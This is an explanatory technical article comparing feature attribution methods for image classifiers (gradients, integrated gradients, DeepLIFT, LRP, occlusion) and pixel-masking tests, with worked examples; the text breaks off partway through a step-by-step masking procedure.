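# Comparing Feature Attribution Methods for Image Classifiers with Pixel-Masking Tests

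## What an attribution claims and how masking pixels tests it

A feature attribution method explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for how much it contributed. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels, and the numbers form a map of the same shape as the image. Different methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A pixel-masking test compares methods by blanking out the pixels that each method ranks highest, running the classifier again and recording how far the score for the class falls. If a ranking has found the pixels the classifier depends on, the score should fall quickly.

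### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns a number for each class it can recognise. These numbers are called class scores, or logits, and S_c(x) is the score of class c. The softmax function, P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k), turns them into probabilities that sum to one. The log-odds between two classes a and b is the logarithm of P_a / P_b, which equals S_a − S_b because the denominators cancel. For example, logits of 3 and 1 give log-odds of 2, so the first class is about 7.4 times as probable as the second.

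For each pixel, the gradient of a class score gives the rate at which the score changes when only that pixel changes very slightly. Backpropagation, which also trains the network, computes all these rates in a single backward pass.

Anyone explaining a classifier has to choose which output to explain. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the logit because a class's probability can rise just from other classes' scores falling. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, which presents the attribution method DeepLIFT, give another reason. Their argument applies to a yes-or-no model whose probability starts at 0.5, with attributions that must add up to the rise in probability. If one input adds 50 to the logit, the probability rises almost to 1 and the input's attribution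 is about 0.5. If two inputs add 100 each, the probability still cannot pass 1, so each attribution is only about 0.25, even though each input adds twice as much to the logit. Attributions to the logit avoid this problem.

### Attribution, reference, replacement

An attribution is the number that a method assigns to one input pixel for its contribution to one output of the classifier on one image. An attribution map, or heatmap, displays these numbers in the shape of the image, usually with red for pixels that raise that output and blue for pixels that lower it.

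A contribution has to be measured against something. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that people who blame a cause implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. They therefore define every attribution relative to a reference, an extra input that stands for absence, and suggest an all-black image for object recognition. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing the reference by asking what one wants to measure differences against. For MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten-digit images, they use black because the background is black. In some methods the reference is implicit. Gradient-times-input, for example, multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, which implicitly measures from black. Attributions satisfy completeness when they add up to the output at the image minus the output at the reference.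 Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and the reference is one of the assumptions they want every study to report.

In a masking test, the replacement is what the tester puts in place of a masked pixel, such as black, the mean colour, a blurred copy of the image, or noise. A control ordering ranks the pixels without using the model, for example at random. It shows how fast the score falls when the ranking carries no information about the classifier.

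Papers use the word "baseline" for all of these. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for the reference, while *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the replacement. The "random masking baseline" in *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) is a control ordering. The word "reference" is ambiguous too, since *Learn to Rank* (2026) fills its masked regions from a black, mean or blurred "reference image". Readers of a published comparison need to know which meaning applies, because changing the reference changes the map, whereas changing the replacement changes the test used to evaluate the map.

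### Which change would matter, and what each pixel contributed

Attribution maps answer two different questions. One is which small change to the image would move the score most. The other is how much each pixel, at the value it has, adds to the score compared with the reference. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call a map of small changes a local attribution and a map of contributions a global attribution. (Both concern a single image; "global" does not mean an average over the dataset.)

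Their example has nothing to do with images. Suppose two investments x₁ and x₂ determine a person's capital in ten years:

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The gradient is 1.05 for x₁ and 10 for x₂, so an extra dollar returns almost ten times as much in the second investment. Suppose the person put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂. Measured from zero, x₁ contributed $105,000 of the final $115,000 and x₂ contributed $10,000 (the paper misprints this as $1,000). The gradients and the contributions rank the investments in opposite orders, but both rankings are correct because the first is about where to put the next dollar and the second is about where the money came from.

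Researchers have treated each answer as obvious. For a linear model, Simonyan and colleagues consider it easy to see that the size of the weights alone defines the importance of the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues start from the practice of multiplying each weight by the value of its feature. The two answers can differ just as much for photographs. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, observe that gradients indicate what change would make an image more or less like a car, rather than what in the image is evidence of a car.

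A map of contributions cannot replace a map of sensitivities either. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that, for moderately rich classes of models, any complete and linear method can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how the model behaves, including near the given input. A method is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions. Integrated gradients, a widely used method that averages gradients along a path from the reference to the image, is both complete and linear. The paper recommends defining the task concretely and then querying the model directly and repeatedly, which often works better than using a general-purpose map. A masking test is a series of such queries, but it is used to grade a map.

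### Why a convincing map is not enough

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper argues that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

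Even a measured benefit to users is weak evidence that a heatmap shows what drove a prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with a rigged heatmap that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words played no special part in any prediction.

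An attribution map that marks only the object in an image may misrepresent the classifier, which can also use evidence from the background. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, deliberately rejected the object's outline as the standard for a good map. In their maps of a handwritten 3, some of the evidence lies on empty background to the left of the digit, where extra strokes would have made it an 8. Their map of a tabby cat marks part of the road under the cat, where the surface resembles fur in colour and texture.

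The opposite error is to accept a map because it follows the object. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared several kinds of attribution map with the output of an edge detector, a filter that does not use the classifier at all, and found some of them strikingly similar. They then replaced a photograph classifier's trained weights with random ones, starting from the output layer and working down. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass, did not change. With gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, the bird in the photograph stayed recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the signs of the attributions had scrambled almost at once. A viewer judging by shape alone would have accepted these maps as explanations of a network that could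 no longer recognise birds.

A map can pass that check and still do poorly when pixels are masked. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of leaf-disease classification, reports maps that depended on the trained weights. Yet removing pixels in order of attribution gave areas under the curve of predicted probability of 0.356 and 0.340, against 0.225 for random removal, where lower is better. The paper's explanation is that a leaf fills most of the frame and carries evidence throughout, so removing one compact region leaves plenty behind. That is reasonable, but we cannot tell from these figures alone whether the maps were poor or the test suited them badly. The question arises only because the paper included random removal as a control. Many applied papers provide less evidence. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) notes that work on detecting generated images typically prints a few maps as illustration,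 from which a reader cannot tell an informative map from a spatial prior, meaning a tendency to highlight the same part of the frame whatever the image contains.

### Masking on a model with a known answer

Jacovi and Goldberg describe heatmaps as claims about which parts of the input matter more to the model's decision than others. Nobody has the correct heatmap for a trained network, so a test has to check what follows from the claim. If the claim is right, erasing the highest-ranked parts should change the decision, and erasing the lowest-ranked parts should not.

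Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of an image to see which ones the classification needed. Bach and colleagues later turned masking into a test of attributions. They rescaled MNIST digits to run from −1 to 1, flipped the sign of pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and compared the fall in the prediction with the fall from flipping random pixels or pixels with near-zero attributions. Flipping only high-scoring background pixels quickly lowered the prediction for threes and fours, which supports their decision not to use object outlines. Samek and colleagues extended the procedure from near-binary pixels to regions of colour photographs.

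A linear model shows what the test measures in the ideal case. Suppose an image has four pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the class score is 0.5 plus the sum of each pixel's weight times its value. Black is both the reference and the replacement.

| Pixel | Weight | Value | Contribution | Score after masking this pixel alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| B | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
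| C | −4 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 3.8 |
| D | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The full image scores 3.0 and the black image 0.5. The contributions add up to the difference of 2.5, as completeness requires. Masking a pixel lowers the score by exactly its contribution, so masking C, whose contribution is negative, raises it. Masking a group lowers the score by the sum of its pixels' contributions, so masking A and C together lowers it by 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0.

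Ranked by contribution, the pixels are in the order A, D, B, C, and masking them one at a time takes the score from 3.0 to 1.2, 0.2, −0.3 and finally 0.5. Ranked by size of gradient, which in a linear model is the size of the weight, the order is B, C, A, D, and the score goes from 3.0 to 2.5, 3.3, 1.5 and 0.5. After two steps, the score has fallen by 2.8 with the contribution ranking but risen by 0.3 with the gradient ranking. The gradient ranking is still correct about the model, but it measures sensitivity to small changes, while setting pixels to black tests their contributions.

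Changing the replacement can change which method scores best, even on a simple linear model. If the tester adds random noise to a pixel instead of blackening it, the size of the effect depends on the pixel's weight but not on its original value. Picard and colleagues prove the corresponding result for linear models in general. Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients are among the methods that score best when the replacement is zero, while the plain gradient scores best when uniform noise is added.

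A linear model cannot capture interactions between pixels. In a trained network, two pixels may carry the same evidence, so that masking either one changes nothing but masking both removes the evidence. A single number per pixel cannot record both facts. Ancona and colleagues make this exact for five methods, including gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and a basic form of DeepLIFT. On a linear model, with zero as the reference, all five give identical attributions, and the attributions for any group of pixels sum to the drop in score when that group is masked. On a nonlinear model, none of the five can match the drop for groups of every size, and their attributions begin to differ.

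When attributions don't match the drops in score on a real network, it is therefore hard to tell whether the attribution method is at fault. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that even established criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, for example when one criterion deletes the highlighted features and the other keeps only those features. The network's score may also change simply because the masked image is unlike any it was trained on. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that distinguished between artefacts of the altered image, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method, so they instead asked which mathematical properties an attribution method should have.

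## How each attribution rule scores the pixels

Most attribution methods for neural networks are variations on backpropagation, and they differ mainly in how they handle nonlinearities. Each layer of a typical image classifier computes weighted sums of its inputs, z = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, where the constant b is the bias. It then passes each sum through a nonlinearity, often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The slope of a ReLU is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so the ordinary gradient through a unit with a negative input is zero. That unit can still matter to the output, because it might have been active on the reference image.

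### The gradient, gradient-times-input and occlusion

The plain gradient scores pixel i as

∂S_c(x) / ∂xᵢ

One forward pass and one backward pass give the scores of all pixels, without a reference input. Saliency maps usually show the absolute value of each score. Ancona and colleagues left the absolute version out of their comparison because it cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. They add the three scores of a colour pixel, one for each input value, to get one number per pixel.

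Gradient-times-input costs the same and scores the pixel as

xᵢ · ∂S_c(x) / ∂xᵢ

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this product as a first-order Taylor approximation. It estimates how far the score would fall if the pixel's value were set to zero, assuming the slope stayed constant. The implicit reference is black only if the preprocessing codes black as zero. Ancona and colleagues scaled MNIST so that the background is −1 and the strokes are 1, which makes zero a mid-grey. In the photographs used as classifier inputs in *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), zero is the mean colour.

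The assumption of a constant slope can fail badly. For a single unit that computes ReLU(x − 10), gradient-times-input gives x a score of 0 at x = 9.999, where the unit is off. At x = 10.001 the output is only 0.001, but the slope is now 1, so x gets a score of 10.001. This score leaves out the bias's contribution of −10, which does not appear on the map. Shrikumar and colleagues use this example to argue for methods that measure a difference from a reference, which give x a score of 0.001 in the second case. In a large network such discrepancies accumulate. Kakati and Puhan tested two sizes of VMamba, a recent image classifier that scans the picture in four directions. The gradient-times-input scores should add up to the class score, but they missed it by a median of 82% on one size and 86% on the other.

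Single-pixel occlusion avoids estimating anything. It replaces one pixel, runs the classifier again and records the drop:

S_c(x) − S_c(x with xᵢ set to the reference value)

Covering one pixel at a time in a 224 by 224 image takes 50,177 forward passes, including one for the original. Covering larger patches takes less computation but changes the attribution map. In a photograph that Ancona and colleagues occluded with grey squares of several sizes, the map concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. Single-pixel occlusion gives the exact effect of removing one pixel, provided the test uses the same replacement, but it misses any evidence that two pixels share.

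### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the image with the average slope on the way to it. The method follows a straight line from the reference x′ to the image x and scores pixel i as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂S_c(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the image. With a black reference, the points on the line are dimmed copies of the image. The scores are complete because the changes along the line add up to the total change between its ends, by the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to a path.

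Occlusion has almost the same form. Ancona and colleagues show that a pixel's occlusion score equals its value times the average slope as that pixel alone rises from zero, with every other pixel at full strength. In integrated gradients all the pixels rise together, so the average also includes slopes from dim images in which the evidence has not saturated.

A program approximates the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points:

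IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ₌₁…ₘ ∂S_c(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

Each point needs a forward and a backward pass. With m = 1, the only point is the image itself, so a zero reference gives gradient-times-input, as Sarpong and Commey point out. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. They advise adding up the attributions, comparing the total with S_c(x) − S_c(x′), and increasing m if the two don't match.

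*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the mismatch in this check equals the numerical error in the total. But errors in individual pixels can cancel in that total, and a masking test depends on the order of the pixels. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) measured both kinds of error while attributing outputs to paths inside a network instead of pixels. The total was within 1% at eight steps, the smallest setting. The lists of top-ranked paths took longer to settle, and at 64 steps they overlapped by more than 0.9 with the lists from 512 steps on the vast majority of images. Anyone ranking pixels should therefore increase m until both the total and the ranking stop changing.

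Because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a pixel that equals the reference always scores zero. Gradient-times-input and DeepLIFT contain the same factor. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gives the example of a blackbird, whose black feathers can contribute nothing when the reference is black. One remedy it describes is to average two maps, one computed with a black reference and one with a white reference. Other remedies average over blurred or noisy references or over training images.

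Sundararajan and colleagues suggest choosing a reference that the network scores near zero, so that the attributions can be read as a breakdown of the score. They add that the reference should also contain no signal. An attacker can make tiny changes to a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and attributions measured from that reference would mix its features with those of the image being explained. A black image and an image of noise both qualify, but Sundararajan and colleagues found that black may show edges more cleanly.

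### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT also measures from a reference, but it compares two states of the network instead of following a line between them. The procedure starts with a forward pass on the reference image, which gives every unit in the network a reference activation. A forward pass on the actual image gives the activations to explain. For a unit t with activation t and reference activation t⁰, the difference-from-reference is Δt = t − t⁰. DeepLIFT divides this difference among the unit's inputs so that the contributions C add up to it:

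Σᵢ C(Δxᵢ, Δt) = Δt

This is completeness, applied at every unit and not only at the output. To carry contributions backwards through many layers, DeepLIFT uses multipliers. The multiplier from x to t is the contribution per unit of difference, m(x, t) = C(Δx, Δt) / Δx. A derivative is the effect of a tiny change divided by that change, and a multiplier is the same ratio for a change of finite size. Multipliers combine by a chain rule of the same form as the one for derivatives. If the xᵢ feed a layer of units yⱼ, which feed z, then

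m(xᵢ, z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · m(yⱼ, z)

One backward pass therefore gives the multiplier from every pixel to the class score, and each pixel's attribution is its multiplier times Δxᵢ. The extra computation over a plain gradient is a forward pass on the reference, whose result a tester can reuse for every image.

It remains to say what the multiplier is across a single operation. For a weighted sum, the Linear rule uses the weight: if y = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ then Δy = Σᵢ wᵢΔxᵢ, and the bias drops out because it is the same in both states. For a nonlinearity y = f(x), which has only one input, the whole of Δy has to come from Δx. The Rescale rule accordingly sets

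m(x, y) = Δy / Δx

When Δx is close to zero the ratio becomes numerically unstable, and the program uses the ordinary derivative, which the ratio approaches anyway.

Rescale treats everything that entered the weighted sum alike. Suppose one input pushed the sum up by 5 and another pulled it down by 4. Rescale sees a net change of 1, computes one multiplier and applies it to both. The RevealCancel rule keeps the two apart. It splits Δx into Δx⁺, the sum of all the positive terms, and Δx⁻, the sum of all the negative ones, and works out an effect for each:

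Δy⁺ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

Δy⁺ is the average of the effect of adding the positive terms to the reference state and the effect of adding them after the negative terms. The positive and negative terms then get separate multipliers, Δy⁺/Δx⁺ and Δy⁻/Δx⁻. If all the terms have the same sign, RevealCancel reduces to Rescale.

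Averaging over orders comes from the Shapley value, a way of dividing a joint payoff in game theory. A player's Shapley value is the average change in the payoff when that player joins, taken over every order in which the players could join. RevealCancel treats the positive terms and the negative terms at each nonlinearity as the only two players, which keeps the computation small.

RevealCancel's extra detail can make scores noisier. If a unit stays below its threshold because its input is only noise, Rescale assigns the input a score of zero, but RevealCancel may credit the positive part of the input for the effect it would have had alone. On simulated DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues got less noisy scores by using Rescale in the convolutional layers, which act as pattern detectors, and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer after them. They also suggest subtracting the average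 contribution over all classes from each class's contribution, since a pixel that raises every logit equally does not change the softmax probabilities.

Some operations fit neither rule. Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT loses completeness if a network multiplies two activations and the implementation uses the ordinary derivative for the product. Their example is h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). The output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 2 at (3, 1). Applying Rescale to the ReLUs and the ordinary derivative to the product gives each input a contribution of 2, for a total of 4. Integrated gradients gives 4/3 and 2/3, which sum to 2.

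Shrikumar and colleagues had already proposed a fix in the 2016 version of DeepLIFT. For a product *ab*, they used the multipliers b⁰ + ½Δb for *a* and a⁰ + ½Δa for *b*, which split the joint term ΔaΔb equally. In the example, *a* and *b* then contribute 1 each, which gives the correct total. Kakati and Puhan build on this rule to cover VMamba, where products of two and three activations occur throughout, along with layer normalisation and smooth nonlinearities. Their attributions add up to the change in the class score to within about two parts in ten million.

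Kakati and Puhan caution that this accuracy doesn't establish faithfulness, because completeness is an accounting property. It doesn't establish that the code is correct either. They planted four bugs in their own program, and one of them, a wrong derivative used only where a unit's activation equals its reference, left the totals intact. They caught it with a different test, which checks that the multipliers approach the ordinary gradient as the reference approaches the image, as they should. This test takes little work and would suit any implementation of DeepLIFT with the Linear and Rescale rules.

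### Three attributions by hand

Small functions show where the rules part. All the references below are zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so gradient-times-input gives x a score of 2 · 0 = 0, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients averages the slope between 0 and 2. The slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½ and the attribution is 2 · ½ = 1. The numerical sum approaches this value as the number of points, m, increases. With m = 5, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slope is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so the result is 2 · (2/5) = 0.8. With m = 25, it is 0.96.

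Under Rescale, the ReLU's multiplier is the change in its output divided by the change in its input. From the reference to x = 2, the input falls from 1 to −1 and the output falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is −1/−2 = ½. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so the multiplier from x to f is (−1) · ½ · (−1) = ½, and the attribution is again 2 · ½ = 1.

**Two pixels with the same evidence.** Let y = min(1, i₁ + i₂), where i₁ = i₂ = 1 and a third pixel i₃ = 1 has no influence. Either of the first two pixels is enough to bring the output to its maximum. Shrikumar and colleagues use this network, without the third pixel, to illustrate saturation. The output is flat once the sum exceeds 1, and here the sum is 2, so all three slopes are 0. Gradient-times-input therefore gives (0, 0, 0), the same score for the two pixels that produce the output as for the one that has no influence.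 Occlusion also gives (0, 0, 0), because blacking out either of the first two pixels leaves the other to keep the output at 1.

On the line from black, i₁ + i₂ = 2α, which reaches 1 at α = ½. The slopes for i₁ and i₂ are 1 before that point and 0 after it, so integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). Rescale gives the same scores. If we write y as 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), the ReLU's input falls by 2 and its output by 1, so the multiplier is ½.

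**Two interacting pixels.** Let o = min(i₁, i₂), with i₁ = 1 and i₂ = 3. A network can compute this as o = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂). The ReLU's input is −2, so it outputs 0 and o = i₁. The slopes of o with respect to i₁ and i₂ are therefore 1 and 0, and gradient-times-input gives (1, 0). Integrated gradients gives the same scores because the pixels are α and 3α on the line from black, so i₁ is always the smaller one and the slopes don't change. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule also gives (1, 0), because the ReLU outputs 0 for both the black reference and the actual input, which makes its multiplier 0/−2 = 0.

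RevealCancel splits the ReLU's input into Δ⁺ = 1, from i₁, and Δ⁻ = −3, from i₂. Adding the positive part first raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 1. Adding it second raises the input from −3 to −2, which leaves the output at 0, so its average effect is 0.5. Adding the negative part first leaves the output at 0, and adding it second lowers the output from 1 to 0, so its average effect is −0.5. The network subtracts the ReLU's output, so i₁ gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and i₂ gets +0.5.

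| Function and input | Gradient-times-input | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT, Rescale | DeepLIFT, RevealCancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(1, i₁ + i₂) at (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| min(i₁, i₂) at (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Occlusion gives (1, 1) for the minimum because blackening either pixel reduces the output from 1 to 0. Each score correctly measures the effect of removing that pixel alone, but the scores add up to 2 when the output is only 1.

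### What replaces the derivative

The agreement between so many columns is no accident. Ancona and colleagues show that several of these methods are one computation with a single part exchanged. An ordinary gradient from the class score to a pixel is a sum over all the paths that connect them through the network. Each path contributes the product of its weights and of the slopes f′(z) at the nonlinearities it crosses. Now replace every slope with some other quantity g(z):

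∂ᵍS_c / ∂xᵢ = Σ over paths (product of the weights) · (product of the g(z))

Different choices of g give different attribution methods when the result is multiplied by the pixel's difference from the reference. Implementing them in software only requires overriding the gradient of each nonlinearity and calling the usual backpropagation routine.

| Method | Factor g at each nonlinearity | Multiplied by | Passes through the network |
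|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | f′(z) | nothing | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient-times-input | f′(z) | xᵢ | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Epsilon-LRP | f(z) / z | xᵢ | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′), where z′ is the value on the reference | xᵢ − x′ᵢ | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | f′(z), with the whole gradient averaged along the line | xᵢ − x′ᵢ | m forward, m backward |
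| Occlusion | none | none | one forward per pixel, plus 1 |

Epsilon-LRP is the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced. It starts with the class score at the output and redistributes it layer by layer. Each unit's share is divided among its inputs in proportion to wᵢxᵢ, the amount each input added to the weighted sum. A small constant, epsilon, in the denominator prevents division by zero. In a ReLU network, epsilon-LRP is equivalent to gradient-times-input, because a ReLU's f(z)/z equals its slope: 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. With a nonlinearity such as the sigmoid, which equals 0.5 at zero, f(z)/z can become enormous for small z. Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP then concentrates its scores on a few pixels and becomes uninformative.

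Guided backpropagation does not fit the scheme, because its rule at a ReLU depends on the signal coming back as well as on z. It passes the signal only if both are positive, so a pixel that lowers the class score can receive a score of 0. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)). When this function's output is positive, increasing x₂ above zero lowers it, but guided backpropagation scores x₂ as 0 for every input.

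The methods that measure contributions coincide on linear models, which have no nonlinearities to treat differently, and also on ReLU networks with no biases when the reference is zero. In such a network, dimming the image by half halves the value of every unit, and no ReLU switches on or off between black and the image. The gradient is constant along that line, which makes integrated gradients equal to gradient-times-input. The reference activations are all 0, so Rescale's factor is f(z)/z, the same as in epsilon-LRP, and all four methods become identical. The minimum in the last example is such a network, which is why three of its columns agree. Sarpong and Commey's statement that gradient-times-input is complete only for linear functions is therefore slightly too strong. The two examples in which gradient-times-input failed both contain a bias of 1. In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues also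 traced the difference between LRP and DeepLIFT to biases.

With biases, Rescale and integrated gradients still tend to agree. The Rescale factor is the average slope of one nonlinearity between its reference value and its actual value, while integrated gradients averages the slope of the entire network between the two images. If there is only one nonlinearity along a path through the network, the two averages are the same. If there are several in a row, Rescale multiplies their separate averages, while integrated gradients averages their product, which generally gives a different result. Ancona and colleagues found very high correlation between the methods in their experiments and recommend Rescale as a faster approximation, except for networks that multiply activations together.

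### The axioms and what they leave open

Sundararajan and colleagues justify integrated gradients by its mathematical properties, starting with two axioms. Sensitivity requires that if the image and the reference differ in just one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. Gradients violate this axiom on the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is flat above x = 1. Guided backpropagation violates it too. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, however they are implemented.

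DeepLIFT passes the first test and fails the second. Consider

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inner parts of f and g differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both networks output 0, so the two networks compute the same function. At (3, 1) the output is 1. In f, the outer ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so Rescale's multiplier is ½ and the attributions are (1.5, −0.5). In g, the outer ReLU's input goes from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1. The inner ReLU(x₁ − 1) rises by 2 while x₁ rises by 3, which gives attributions of (2, −1). Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks because it uses only gradients of the function as a whole. Sarpong and Commey list Rescale as implementation-invariant in their comparison of methods, but this pair of networks is a counterexample.

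The objection matters in practice because training could end at either set of weights, depending on the random starting point, so identical behaviour could receive two different explanations. A masking test uses only inputs and outputs, so it would treat f and g as the same model. Here it would also score the two maps the same, because both rank x₁ above x₂. RevealCancel happens to give (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, but the rule doesn't guarantee the same attributions for every pair of equivalent networks.

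Integrated gradients satisfies several further axioms: completeness, linearity, a zero score for any input that the function ignores, and symmetry. Symmetry means that two inputs get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the image and the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method with these properties. They claimed that only methods that integrate gradients along a path from the reference to the image can satisfy the axioms other than symmetry, and that among these, only the one that uses a straight line preserves symmetry.

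Both steps had gaps. The first borrows a theorem about sharing costs, in which more demand never lowers the cost and nobody's share is negative. Neural networks need not satisfy either condition, and Lundstrom and colleagues constructed a counterexample from a path that doubles back on itself. They repaired the result by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that if the score never falls as the inputs move from the reference towards the image, no attribution may be negative. The methods that remain are averages over paths that never double back. On symmetry, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) explains that a path can be straight whenever two inputs match and bend otherwise. The paper therefore also requires that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, not affect the attributions.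 Among methods that use a single path without doubling back, only integrated gradients meets both conditions.

The Shapley value also satisfies Sundararajan and colleagues' axioms, but it averages over many paths instead of using a single one. Each path switches the pixels from reference to image one at a time, in a different order. Sundararajan and colleagues object that this is impractical. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000! orders, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network on partly switched images that may look like nothing in the training data. The calculation is easy for min(i₁, i₂) at (1, 3), where the Shapley value is (0.5, 0.5) and integrated gradients gives (1, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

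This concession gives DeepLIFT's defenders a reply. RevealCancel also returns (0.5, 0.5), and its designers consider (1, 0) misleading because it hides that the output would be zero without i₂. The case for (1, 0) is that i₁ alone sets the level, since the output would be the same if i₂ were 2 or 30. Both points are true, and an axiom that forbids dependence on the implementation doesn't determine which one a map should show. A user who wants to know which pixels the output requires has reason to prefer the even split.

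The minimum shows another weakness of integrated gradients. At (1, 1.01) its attribution is (1, 0), and at (1.01, 1) it is (0, 1), so a barely visible change in the image moves all the credit from one pixel to the other. Lundstrom and colleagues identify a common class of functions on which such jumps can occur. At an exact tie, the line from black runs along the function's crease, where no gradient exists, so integrated gradients is undefined. Software still returns a value, because most libraries set the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0. A network that computes i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂) then yields (1, 0) at (1, 1), while the equivalent i₂ − ReLU(i₂ − i₁) yields (0, 1). At these rare points, the computed scores break both symmetry and implementation invariance.

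An even split is not always more sensible, though. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the function x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂ at (2, 2), with zero as the reference. The Shapley value divides the output equally between the two inputs, because the product is zero if either input is zero. Integrated gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the output, because x₁ makes up 100 of the 101 factors in the product. They find this split fairer. They doubt that any single attribution method is best, and expect that some applications will require properties that rule out integrated gradients.

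## Running a masking test step by step

Several attribution methods satisfy the axioms, so researchers also compare them by experiment. A masking test uses only the order in which each method ranks the pixels.

1. Fix a trained classifier and a set of images. For each image, choose the class to follow and whether to record its logit or its probability. Call the recorded number f.
2. Compute each method's attribution map on the unaltered image.
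3. Combine the red, green and blue attributions of each pixel into one number.
4. Rank the pixels, or larger regions, from highest to lowest, with a fixed rule for ties.
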